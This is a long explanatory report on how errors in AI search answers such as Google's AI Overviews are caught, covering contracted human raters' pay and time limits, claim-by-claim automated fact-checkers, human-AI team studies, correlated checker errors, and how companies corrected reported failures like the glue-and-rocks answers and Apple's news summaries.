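A company can improve its chances of finding faults by sampling some topics more heavily. If it used all 72,000 checks on a topic that accounts for 1% of Overviews, raters would see one answer in 260 on that topic instead of one in 26,000, and would find faults there 100 times sooner. But nobody would check the other 99%, so most companies would presumably split the checks among topics.

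Testers can also write the searches themselves instead of sampling them at random. Common Sense Media did this in 2,624 tests of AI Overview and AI Mode, and 1,500 raters could do more than that in an hour. It used accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. On 214 prompts that clearly called for a crisis line or a medical referral, AI Overview supplied one only 58% of the time. Both features sometimes recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had stopped operating in 2023. Random sampling might have taken a long time to find enough such searches to show a pattern.

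The testers chose the prompts, so the 58% doesn't estimate how often Google fails children in general. Written tests are also only as good as the testers' guesses about what might go wrong. Before the Overview about eating rocks appeared, it would have been hard to think of testing how many rocks a person should eat.

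## What do the people who rate AI search answers do?

The people who check Google's AI Overviews work for outside contractors. They read an answer, compare it with web pages and score it, usually under a time limit. The best-documented contractor is GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. Most of what outsiders know about the work there comes from current and former raters. Many of them spoke anonymously, and some were in a pay dispute with the company, so their complaints call for some caution, but their descriptions of the job agree fairly well.

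GlobalLogic has long employed "generalist raters" to assess ordinary search results. In 2023 it began hiring "super raters" to evaluate Google's AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, summarising WIRED's reporting. Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25 super raters, had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade (Fraizer, 2025, *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*). Most super raters have a master's degree or doctorate, though not necessarily in the subjects they check.

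### From the queue to the final score

Suppose the queue randomly assigns a rater the invented answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril. She follows Google's style guide and a set workflow, and checks whether the response answers the query accurately. Raters who spoke to the Guardian in September 2025 said they checked grounding as well as facts. She therefore opens the hospital leaflet and finds the passage about occasional doses, where she may notice that it covers only people with healthy kidneys. Then she enters her score.

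A second rater may get the same case and score it differently. The raters then hold a "consensus" meeting to resolve the difference. One rater told Bansal that these meetings are long and sometimes last days.

If one rater spotted the kidney condition and the other missed it, talking is probably the quickest way to get the score right. But raters also told the Guardian about social pressure in these meetings, so the agreed score may reflect only the judgement of the more insistent person. The meetings can also hide useful disagreement. If two raters working separately disagree on a fifth of drug answers, the company learns that its instructions are unclear or that the cases are hard. Unless somebody keeps the original scores, the matching scores from the meetings look more certain than they are.

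Google's public rulebook for raters is mainly about web pages. The latest version, *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long and dated 11 September 2025. It was still current in April 2026, according to *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026) on TheGuideX, a blog for website owners. Raters use two main scales. Page Quality (Lowest to Highest) measures how well a page achieves its purpose, and Needs Met (Fails to Meet to Fully Meets) measures how helpful a result is to the person who typed the query.

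The September update added three examples of AI Overviews to Google's search quality rater guidelines. Haynes (2025), who writes about search, found one rated "slightly meets" and two rated "fails to meet", so all three showed raters poor Overviews. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports that Google called the update minor.

A Needs Met score alone can't show whether a poor answer was false, out of date or off the point. Some tasks come with their own instructions, which Google tells raters to follow instead, and the style guide that Bansal's source mentioned may be one of these. Google doesn't appear to have published it, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing condition, like the one about kidneys, counts as an error.

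Another rater told Bansal that the model had become more accurate over time but that they had still seen it get things wrong 25% of the time. That figure is one person's impression of the cases they happened to get, so it isn't comparable with the error rates from the audits.

### What Google does with a rating

Google often compares versions of its search software with a "side-by-side" test. A rater looks at two sets of results, one from the current version and one from a proposed improvement, and judges whether the pages in each set are a helpful match for the query.

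Suppose raters compare two versions of the Overview system on 1,000 queries, preferring the new version on 540 and the old one on 460. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 80 such tests, so Google launches the new version. On the ibuprofen query, however, the old version had kept the kidney condition and the new one dropped it. The rater noticed and correctly preferred the old answer, and her judgement was counted among the 460.

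In September 2025, the Guardian credited raters with making Google's AI seem smart. Google replied that raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work, but that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", as quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*.

That is hard to reconcile with what some raters say they did. Fraizer reports that Levario often graded and rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products. Outlook Business says that super raters edited and rewrote AI Overviews and replies from the Gemini chatbot, and Goreja (2025) describes the job as rating, rewriting and testing responses. Outlook Business and Goreja rely on WIRED, so they count as one account.

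A company can measure an answer's quality with a score alone, so if it pays people to rewrite answers, it probably plans to use the new text, usually for fine-tuning. Engineers fine-tune a model by training it on pairs of questions and good answers, which makes it more likely to produce similar answers. If Google did this with the rewrites, the raters did change its models.

Google's statement could still be true in a narrow sense. Its term "quality raters" might not include super raters, and the effect is arguably not "direct" when an engineer trains a model on a rater's text. But Google goes a little further in its guidelines for raters, which say that ratings also help improve search engines "by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results". The raters who spoke to the Guardian can't settle the question because they knew little about how Google used their work.

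Neither use of ratings stops a bad answer that is already on someone's screen. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* quotes a generalist rater named Alex, who said that raters are "like the lifeguards on the beach". Raters can't intervene as directly as lifeguards, though, because they have no power to withdraw a live answer.

The gap matters most when news is breaking. Bansal reports that after the commentator Charlie Kirk was shot in September 2025, an AI Overview misidentified someone as a potential suspect. The queries raters check are more routine, and it is unclear how Google handles breaking news. Because raters can take days to settle a score, their review would not have helped the person wrongly named.

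### Fifteen minutes for 500 words

One rater told the Guardian that the time allowed for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and another had 10 minutes. A response could be up to about 500 words long.

The Overviews in Xu and colleagues' sample made about 13 claims on average, so a rater would have 69 seconds per claim with 15 minutes, or 46 seconds with 10 minutes. In that time, the rater has to find the right source, read enough of it to understand the context, and decide whether it supports the claim. A 500-word response probably contains more than 13 claims, which would leave less time for each.

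A union survey suggests that some raters get even less. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. Respondents worked for 28 contractors in jobs ranging from search rating to content writing, and only some of the work was for Google. The percentages are a poor guide to Google's raters as a group, but the interviews are useful because they show how workers do the checking.

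One GlobalLogic worker on Google projects said she fact-checked all day with five minutes per task, which would allow 23 seconds for each claim in an average Overview. A worker at Telus, another Google contractor, had five minutes to review a video that could last three hours, and said that raters who went over the limit lost pay for the extra time. About 110 respondents (69%) had time targets, and more than half of them said the targets were often too short to complete the task accurately.

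More than 60% said they sometimes escalated or skipped tasks because of the time limit, and 33% did so frequently every week. This could distort the results even if every score is correct. If raters skip the answers that take longest to check, the scored answers are no longer a random sample, even if the queue hands out answers at random. Suppose a tenth of answers are technical and 30% of those are wrong, compared with 7% of the rest. The true error rate is 9.3%. If raters skip half the technical answers and nobody else picks them up, the measured rate will be 8.2%.

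Raters have a better reason to skip a task when they don't understand the subject. Google's public guidelines let them release tasks they lack the expertise to rate, such as a query about the secretion of the hormone cortisol. Raters who release many tasks may have to explain why. But Google changed its policy for specialised AI responses in late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who cite TechCrunch's reporting on Gemini. Google had encouraged raters to pass such work to someone more knowledgeable, then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

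That keeps difficult answers in the sample, but some of the scores will be unreliable. A rater with no medical training could give the ibuprofen answer a good score because it is clear and the leaflet mentions occasional doses. One rater who spoke to the Guardian was editing text about chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Futurism quotes her as saying that she "pictured a person sitting in their car" after the diagnosis and googling what she was editing.

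Raters can also be wrong when they reject an answer. An evaluator for a GlobalLogic subcontractor told the union researchers about a response suggesting that ginkgo, a herbal supplement, could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause. The evaluator called this "completely false", but in 2013 the American Academy of Neurology judged that one ginkgo extract probably does help. The evaluator's worry about people treating themselves is reasonable, but a specialist would have marked the answer down because "control" may well be too strong, rather than because the claim was completely false.

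Andrew Lauzon, a super rater and union member, said in a video interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters who didn't know something were told to save time by asking Gemini instead of doing their own research. AI Overviews also run on Gemini models, so Gemini may repeat the mistakes that raters are supposed to catch. If its answer is wrong about occasional ibuprofen being fine for everyone on lisinopril, asking it will only make the rater more confident in the faulty answer.

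Training doesn't seem to make up for the lack of time. Only 15% of survey respondents called their training highly effective, and only 13% said they were never assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A GlobalLogic worker described a 97% accuracy target based on documents that did not cover the range of responses raters saw. Elsewhere in the survey, an AI fact-checker complained of three or four revisions to the instructions "back to back to back". When the rules change that often, scores might fall because the answers got worse or only because raters are applying a stricter rule.

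### How many raters there are, and how long they stay

The Guardian reported that the specialist team had grown to almost 2,000 before the total rater workforce shrank to about 1,500, the figure used in the previous section. Fraizer reports 1,800 workers at GlobalLogic in January 2025 and about 1,400 raters that May. These counts may not cover exactly the same people, and they leave out Google's other contractors. Shannon Wait, a union organiser, estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten firms. According to TheGuideX, about 16,000 people use the search guidelines.

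Pay varies a good deal, even among people who do the same job.

| Workers | Reported hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist raters at GlobalLogic | From $16 | Fraizer |
| Full-time super raters, initially | $28–32 | Outlook Business |
| Later recruits through other firms | $18–22 | Outlook Business |
| All data workers in the union survey | $15 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |

The gap between the two groups of specialists is consistent with Fraizer's statement that subcontracted workers earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. Pay for rating AI answers was already low in 2023, when contractors reviewing Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

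Pay affects the quality of oversight partly because it affects who stays. Respondents to the union survey had spent a median of one year with their current employer, and only 21% had stayed for more than three years. Someone who has checked hundreds of drug answers presumably knows where the answers tend to leave out conditions, and the employer loses that knowledge when they leave.

The dispute over pay also made it harder for raters to talk to each other. In January 2025, Levario and other union members circulated a survey about pay and conditions on GlobalLogic's internal social channels. Two weeks later, the company banned use of the channels during working hours, and in February it fired Levario. Fortune (2025) reported on the resulting labour complaint. By May, according to Fraizer, GlobalLogic had forbidden some content moderators to ask each other too many questions, while still expecting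 97% accuracy from them. Whatever the reason for the rule, it made it harder for raters to get help with doubtful cases.

More than 200 contractors lost their jobs in at least two rounds in August 2025, WIRED reported in September. Lauzon, who was one of them, said the only reason he got was a "ramp-down on the project", according to Sakshi Post. Some workers suspected retaliation for organising, and others feared that they had been training their own replacements. One respondent to the union survey had rated AI tasks "that were literally about rating AI tasks", which makes the fear of replacement plausible but doesn't explain the dismissals. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for their employees' working conditions.

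There seems to be no newer public count of the raters. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) covers a July 2026 petition, but Google's own staff signed it.

### Other companies

Much less is known about the people who check answers for Google's competitors. Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity don't appear to have disclosed how many people rate their AI search answers, what instructions raters follow or how long they get for each answer. Some respondents to the union survey may have worked on these companies' products, but the published results don't separate responses by client. More is known about Google because its raters have a union that collects their accounts and the company publishes at least some of its rules. The larger amount of evidence doesn't show that Google treats its raters worse or checks its answers less carefully than its competitors do.

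The clearest evidence about OpenAI concerns a job other than rating search answers. According to Fraizer, Time found in 2023 that the company had paid contractors in Kenya less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content. This work can help keep abusive text out of a model's answers, but it doesn't involve checking whether a search answer is true.

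## Does a person, a machine or the two together catch more errors?

The most direct comparison comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and an AI checker judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to users. People judged 75.1% of them correctly, the AI checker 87.7%, and a combination of the two 89.3%. This ranking changes with who does the checking, what they can see and what kind of error they are looking for.

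### What people miss

The 475 people in that experiment came from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies. Jain and colleagues screened them for general competence but not for skill in checking facts. The participants could search the web and checked about 25 sentences an hour. Other, more careful human raters supplied the correct verdicts. The machine therefore beat ordinary people working quickly, which is easier than beating people in general. The scoring also penalized honest doubt by counting "Can't confidently assess" as a mistake.

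Showing people a machine's answer can help or mislead them, depending on whether the machine is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers. On questions the model got right, they were 17.4 percentage points more accurate than people working alone. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance, and people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

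This is a fairly mild case of automation bias, since these participants did no worse overall than people without help. But a reviewer's job is to catch the machine's errors, and the help was of little use when the machine was wrong. Participants who worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same pattern.

Rare errors are also hard to catch because people who almost never find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading is slower and more deliberate than scanning a picture, so the exact numbers won't apply to raters, but a rater who has approved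 50 answers about drugs in a row is probably reading the 51st less closely.

The material reviewers are given also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check short AI answers about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had to ask the model for these "plausible but incorrect answers" because it had answered every question correctly.

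People with the three paragraphs were faster than people with the full article and about as accurate. People with explanations were also faster, but they accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. The prompt had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. But a search engine that asks a model to explain its own answer would be making much the same request.

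The good result for paragraphs may not extend to answers that leave out a condition. One paragraph could expose most of the planted errors, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland. For the invented answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril, software that matches wording would find the leaflet's line about occasional doses. If the warning about kidneys were in another section, the reviewer might never see it. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full document may be better for complex answers, and cite an earlier study in which people working from excerpts missed more of the key information.

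### How an automated checker works

Most automated checkers work claim by claim, like the one Xu and colleagues used on AI Overviews. A well-known early example is SAFE, which Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE uses a language model to break a long response into individual claims, run web searches for each one and check it against the results. Before searching, SAFE also rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense by itself, and drops claims it rates as irrelevant to the question.

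A checker would probably split the invented ibuprofen answer into three claims:

- An occasional dose of ibuprofen is usually fine with lisinopril.
- Regular use of ibuprofen can raise blood pressure.
- Regular use of ibuprofen can harm the kidneys.

The checker searches for each claim, finds pages that roughly match it and marks all three as supported. The condition about healthy kidneys isn't in the answer, so it isn't on the list of claims, and nothing prompts the checker to look for it. A strict judge might notice that the leaflet's reassurance is narrower than the first claim. But a method that starts from the answer's claims is poorly suited to finding omissions.

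Checkers can also skip claims in an answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports the criticism that SAFE's relevance step discards many claims it could have checked. Those claims would reach the user unchecked, and the checker's score would cover only the rest.

Much of the later work tries to make checking cheaper. VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact skips the search when the model is confident about a claim, which saves money but means that confident mistakes are never checked against outside evidence. EAVer (2026) groups related claims and stores evidence so that the checker doesn't repeat searches.

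The time a check takes matters because a search engine has to answer almost at once. The DeepMind checker judges each sentence 50 times, takes the most common verdict, and uses the share of usable runs that agree as its confidence. An answer with ten sentences would need 500 runs, each with its own web research. That is reasonable for a sample, but hard to imagine for all the billions of Overviews that Google shows each day.

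### How far people and checkers agree

Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. They examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76.

More detailed evidence comes from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's trained judges on 6,742 sentences from AI answers. GPT-4o and a judge each read the first passage a sentence cited and labelled its support for the sentence as "full support", "partial support" or "no support". They chose the same label 56% of the time. If both had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did, they would have matched about 34% of the time.

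GPT-4o was more lenient than the people. When a person found that the cited passage didn't support a sentence at all, GPT-4o agreed only 39% of the time. It chose partial support in 44% of these cases and full support in the other 17%. If the people were right, GPT-4o rated about one in six unsupported sentences as fully supported.

But the people were often wrong. Another person judged a sample of the disagreements again, and sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. NIST's judges had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. They had also approved some sentences that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they remembered the fact from elsewhere. GPT-4o, by contrast, sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and in one case it failed to distinguish police from security specialists.

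On another 4,165 sentences, the judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. These sentences came from different questions, which may explain part of the rise. The rest could be automation bias, or the label may have led judges to look again and find text they had missed. The agreement rate doesn't show how much each of these contributed, so a high rate doesn't prove that a company's reviewers are checking carefully.

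Automated checkers are better at comparing whole systems than at judging single sentences. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the 45 competing systems in a similar order. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a related task, judging whether documents were relevant to a question. A group of newer models reproduced the human ranking of systems well, but was less consistent on individual questions. Errors in both directions partly cancel out over thousands of judgements. A checker can therefore be accurate enough to show that a new version of AI Overviews is better than the old one, but not to decide which answers to block.

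How closely people and models agree also depends on how difficult the judgement is. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* cites a correlation of only 0.62 between people and a language model in an evaluation of AI search. But when the audit's researchers used GPT-4o-mini to sort queries by topic, it agreed with them on all 50 test queries.

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five checkers on 14 sets of claims that people had already labelled. The two best had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 77.4% and 76.2%. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50%.) But they often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 sets, both checkers flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. They agreed less on sets where unsupported claims were uncommon, as they usually are in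 search.

The checkers also misjudged how many errors there were. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated a system's share of unsupported claims by as much as 13 percentage points. When a single unsupported claim made the whole response fail, it underestimated the share of failed responses by as much as 30 points. Some of the other checkers overestimated the errors on the same set.

Their most worrying finding for search is that, in summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that reused much of the source's wording. The ibuprofen answer is this sort of error, since it repeats the leaflet almost word for word but leaves out one condition.

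Human labels can fix part of the problem. Godbole and Jia adjusted one checker's threshold using human-labelled examples from one system, then tested it on five others. On a set of question-answering responses, the average error in the estimated rate fell from 14.4 percentage points to 3.4. The adjustment makes the estimated rate more accurate, but the checker can still flag the wrong claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are now old models, and the newer model that Xu and colleagues used did much better in their small test. These results are therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistakes checkers make than to how often they make them today.

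### When both checks make the same mistake

A second check helps most when it fails on different answers from the first. The Overview about Jake Paul's boxing win cited a satirical post. A checker that compared the Overview with that post would approve it, and one that ran its own web search might find the same post and approve the Overview too. If the same model writes and checks the answer, it may misread a page the same way both times.

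Models from different companies can also share mistakes. When Thakur and colleagues gave the disputed sentences to Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, it mostly sided with OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) measured this more directly by asking people and four AI models to spot synthetic images in legal evidence. It then scored how closely any two of them matched in which images they got right, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (right and wrong on exactly the same images). Pairs of models scored between 0.66 and 0.84, and a person paired with a model scored between 0.26 and 0.34.

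Suppose an automated checker misses 20 of 100 wrong answers, and a second checker then reads everything. If the two checkers miss shares *p* and *q* of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, they both miss a share of *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). The table uses the middle of each range from the image study.

| Second checker | Share it misses alone | Correlation with the first | Wrong answers that pass both |
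|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 20% | 0 | 4 |
| A person | 20% | 0.30 | 9 |
| A similar model | 20% | 0.75 | 16 |
| A less careful person | 50% | 0.30 | 16 |
| The same model, same verdicts | 20% | 1 | 20 |

A person who misses half the errors is as useful a second check here as a similar model that misses only a fifth. The correlations come from images and include cases where both judges were right, so the numbers for search answers could be quite different. The table also leaves out false alarms, which a less careful person might raise more often. The person's advantage depends on whether they form a separate opinion. If the reviewer sees the machine's verdict first and tends to accept it, the correlation rises and the second check becomes less useful.

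People also make some of the same mistakes as each other. Jain and colleagues had several people rate each sentence, and taking the majority verdict raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five people had each been right 75.1% of the time and their mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. Presumably some sentences were hard for nearly everyone, perhaps because every search returned the same misleading page, and adding reviewers helps less with those sentences.

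### Whether teams beat the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to test whether a person working with an AI does better than either alone. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

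The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate on each:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
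| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so poor judgment about when to overrule the machine could easily undo its advantage.

Teams also seem poorly suited to checking answers. They lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options, such as accurate or inaccurate, and gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, though that gain could be due to chance. A rater who rewrites a faulty Overview may therefore benefit more from AI help than one who only scores it.

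Most of that research used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second number comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the results may contain some errors. Even so, better models don't seem to have made people and AI together outperform the better of the two.

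In some recent experiments, though, people and AI together have done better than either alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court filings on their own were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. With its help, they were generally more accurate than the AI and caught most of its mistakes. *CANDY* (2025) tested people on Chinese misinformation. On one set of claims, the model alone got 78% right, while groups of people without it got 58–73%. With the model's help, the groups got 79–85%, and web search raised this to 81–88%.

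In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams of people and AIs answered 81.7% of questions correctly. People alone answered just over a third correctly, and using the best AI on the team for each question would have given about three-quarters. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both of the AI responses they saw. People mostly helped by choosing between AI answers, which a reviewer who is shown only one answer can't do.

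The pooled results average very different experiments, so these successes don't refute them. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) offers a reason the results vary so much. It shows mathematically that a team can beat both members only if at least one of them can recognise and correct the other's mistakes. In seven clinical case studies, a very strong algorithm sometimes made this harder, because people stopped correcting it. Teams could still do well despite some automation bias, as long as the people and the algorithm made mistakes on different cases.

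A company can also give people only the cases where the machine is weak, so that they aren't asked to overrule a stronger machine. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the work, though they warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. Jain and colleagues let the human majority decide whenever their AI checker's confidence was 62% or lower. That happened for 280 of the 1,918 sentences, and on those the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people.

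This produced about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and at the speed the participants worked, each extra correct verdict would have taken around two hours of human labour. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it did well on these same sentences, so the result is probably slightly inflated, although other thresholds helped too.

Better displays helped more than dividing the work had. When people saw the checker's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its verdict, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. This evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Displays that added the AI's label, explanation and confidence led people to rely too much on the AI. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the displays that pushed them towards a verdict made them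 less accurate.

Sorting by confidence also prevents people from correcting the AI's confident mistakes. The version that scored 89.3% still got about 205 sentences wrong, and roughly 125 of these were confident AI verdicts that no human rating could change.

When faults are very rare, people reviewing flagged answers can face the same problem as Wolfe's volunteers. Suppose a dangerous fault affects one answer in 1,000, and an automated checker catches 90% of the faults but also flags 5% of the good answers. Out of a million answers, it would flag 900 faulty ones and nearly 50,000 good ones. Only about one in 57 flagged answers would have a real fault, so reviewers might let through many of the faults that the checker had caught.

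### Which errors suit which checker

Machines are the better choice for checking names, dates and numbers that the cited page states plainly. Checking them takes a lot of careful reading, and even NIST's trained judges overlooked lines in the middle of short passages. One Overview denied that Yo-Yo Ma was in a hall of fame while citing a page that listed him. A machine should catch that sort of error if it reads the whole page.

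Catching an answer that repeats a page's false claims takes a person who recognises the page as satire, or a checker that uses different sources. Reading the cited page more carefully won't help. When the evidence is mixed and the checker's confidence is low, several people should judge the answer separately, seeing the evidence but not the machine's verdict.

Spotting a missing condition takes someone who knows the subject, but that person doesn't have to read every answer. In TREC's 2025 evaluation, language models drew up lists of facts that a good answer should contain, and NIST's assessors corrected some of the lists by hand. A model then checked the competing answers against the lists. A pharmacist could prepare a similar list for a question about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, and include "only if your kidneys are healthy" among the essential facts. A model could then check each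 new version of the answer for that condition, even if the wording changed. This works without a fixed text to approve, but only for questions common or dangerous enough for somebody to write the list in advance.

Errors that an automated checker approves with high confidence are the hardest to assign to a reviewer, because they aren't flagged. People can find them only by reading a random sample of the answers that passed. A company that sends its reviewers only flagged answers won't learn how many errors its checker misses.

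## What happens after a wrong answer is reported?

When a wrong answer gets past both the raters and the software, somebody has to notice it and complain before it is corrected. Google has sometimes fixed a fault within a day of a public complaint. But the quickest remedy is usually to stop showing the answer, and the same mistake can still appear when the question is worded differently.

### Five ways to correct an answer

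Companies rarely publish how long a correction takes. The times in this table are rough estimates, based on how the software works and on the cases that follow.

| Response | Likely time | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the answer to one query | Hours | Other wordings of the question, and the cause of the error |
| Block a class of queries | Hours to days | Queries that the software doesn't recognise as part of the class |
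| Change the rules on sources | Days to weeks | Mistakes the model makes with acceptable sources |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Errors that come from the web pages it retrieves |
| Withdraw the feature | Hours on a website, weeks on phones | The original fault, if the company later restores the feature |

If a pharmacist reports the hypothetical answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril, which left out the condition about healthy kidneys, Google could remove it within hours. But someone who typed "lisinopril and Advil" (a brand of ibuprofen) might still get it. Blocking AI answers to every question about drug interactions would cover both searches, but it would also remove many sound answers. A stricter rule on sources probably wouldn't help, because the model took the advice from a respectable hospital leaflet that included the condition, and then left the condition out.

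Retraining is the only one of the five that might stop the model from dropping conditions. Engineers could fine-tune it on answers that keep them, but would then have to check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else. That takes far too long to correct an answer about something that happened this morning. Raziye Buse Çetin of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, told Bansal that companies handle such cases reactively, with classifiers, filters and blocking tools, because they can't fix them in the model.

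### Glue and rocks, May 2024

Google faced its first wave of public complaints about AI Overviews within weeks of the US launch. Users posted screenshots of answers that suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick and eating a rock a day. Google published its explanation on 30 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024). That was about a week after the screenshots began to spread widely.

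Google traced the rocks answer to a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. Hardly any serious pages discussed the question, so the model had little else to draw on. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, so in both cases the model had followed a source it found.

The company said it had made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited satire and humour, and restricted the use of forum posts and similar material where they might mislead. It also stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of queries where they hadn't proved helpful. These changes affect far more than the two answers that caused the trouble. But the later Overview about Jake Paul's boxing win still relied on a satirical post.

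Google also complained about faked screenshots. It said that Overviews on leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant, among others, had never appeared, and encouraged people to run the searches themselves. Repeating a search is a weak test, because answers vary between searches and Google may already have removed the one in the screenshot. To investigate a complaint properly, a company needs a copy of what the user saw. Google's feedback form sends one, but when an answer is reported on social media, a screenshot may be the only record.

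### Apple's news summaries, January 2025

Apple withdrew a whole feature just over a month after a complaint from the BBC. The feature used AI to condense several notifications from an iPhone app into one short summary. In December 2024, the BBC complained that a summary of its news alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. In early January, another summary said that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship before he had played the final.

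Apple first promised an update to make clearer which text came from AI. On 16 January 2025, 34 days after the BBC made its complaint public, the company suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software. Most users got the change in the public version on 27 January, and phones without the update could presumably keep producing the summaries. Google, by contrast, can change AI Overviews for everyone at once because they run on its own servers.

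Apple's users lost very little when the company suspended the summaries, since they could still read the headlines that BBC journalists had written. But the suspension didn't fix the fault, and when Apple brought the summaries back later in 2025, it added a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

### The shooting of Charlie Kirk, September 2025

AI Overviews contained other errors besides the false suspect after Kirk was shot. Bansal reports that another Overview repeated unverified claims that Kirk had been on a hit list of supposed enemies of Ukraine. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, described him as "fine and active" when his death was already widely reported. It is unclear who first spotted the errors in the Overviews, and Google doesn't appear to have said when or how it corrected them.

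Some of the trouble comes from combining fresh pages with an older model. Chirag Shah, who studies search at the University of Washington, told Bansal that retrieval finds the latest news, but the model that writes the answer finished training weeks or months earlier. The two don't always fit together. The pages may also be wrong. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, pointed out that even police and other officials were correcting their statements as events unfolded.

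Google had said in May 2024 that it aimed not to show Overviews on hard news, where facts need to be current and accurate. To follow that rule, software has to recognise news queries, which is difficult in the first minutes of a story. On the day of the shooting, a search for Kirk's name changed from a request for his biography in the morning to a question about his killing by the afternoon.

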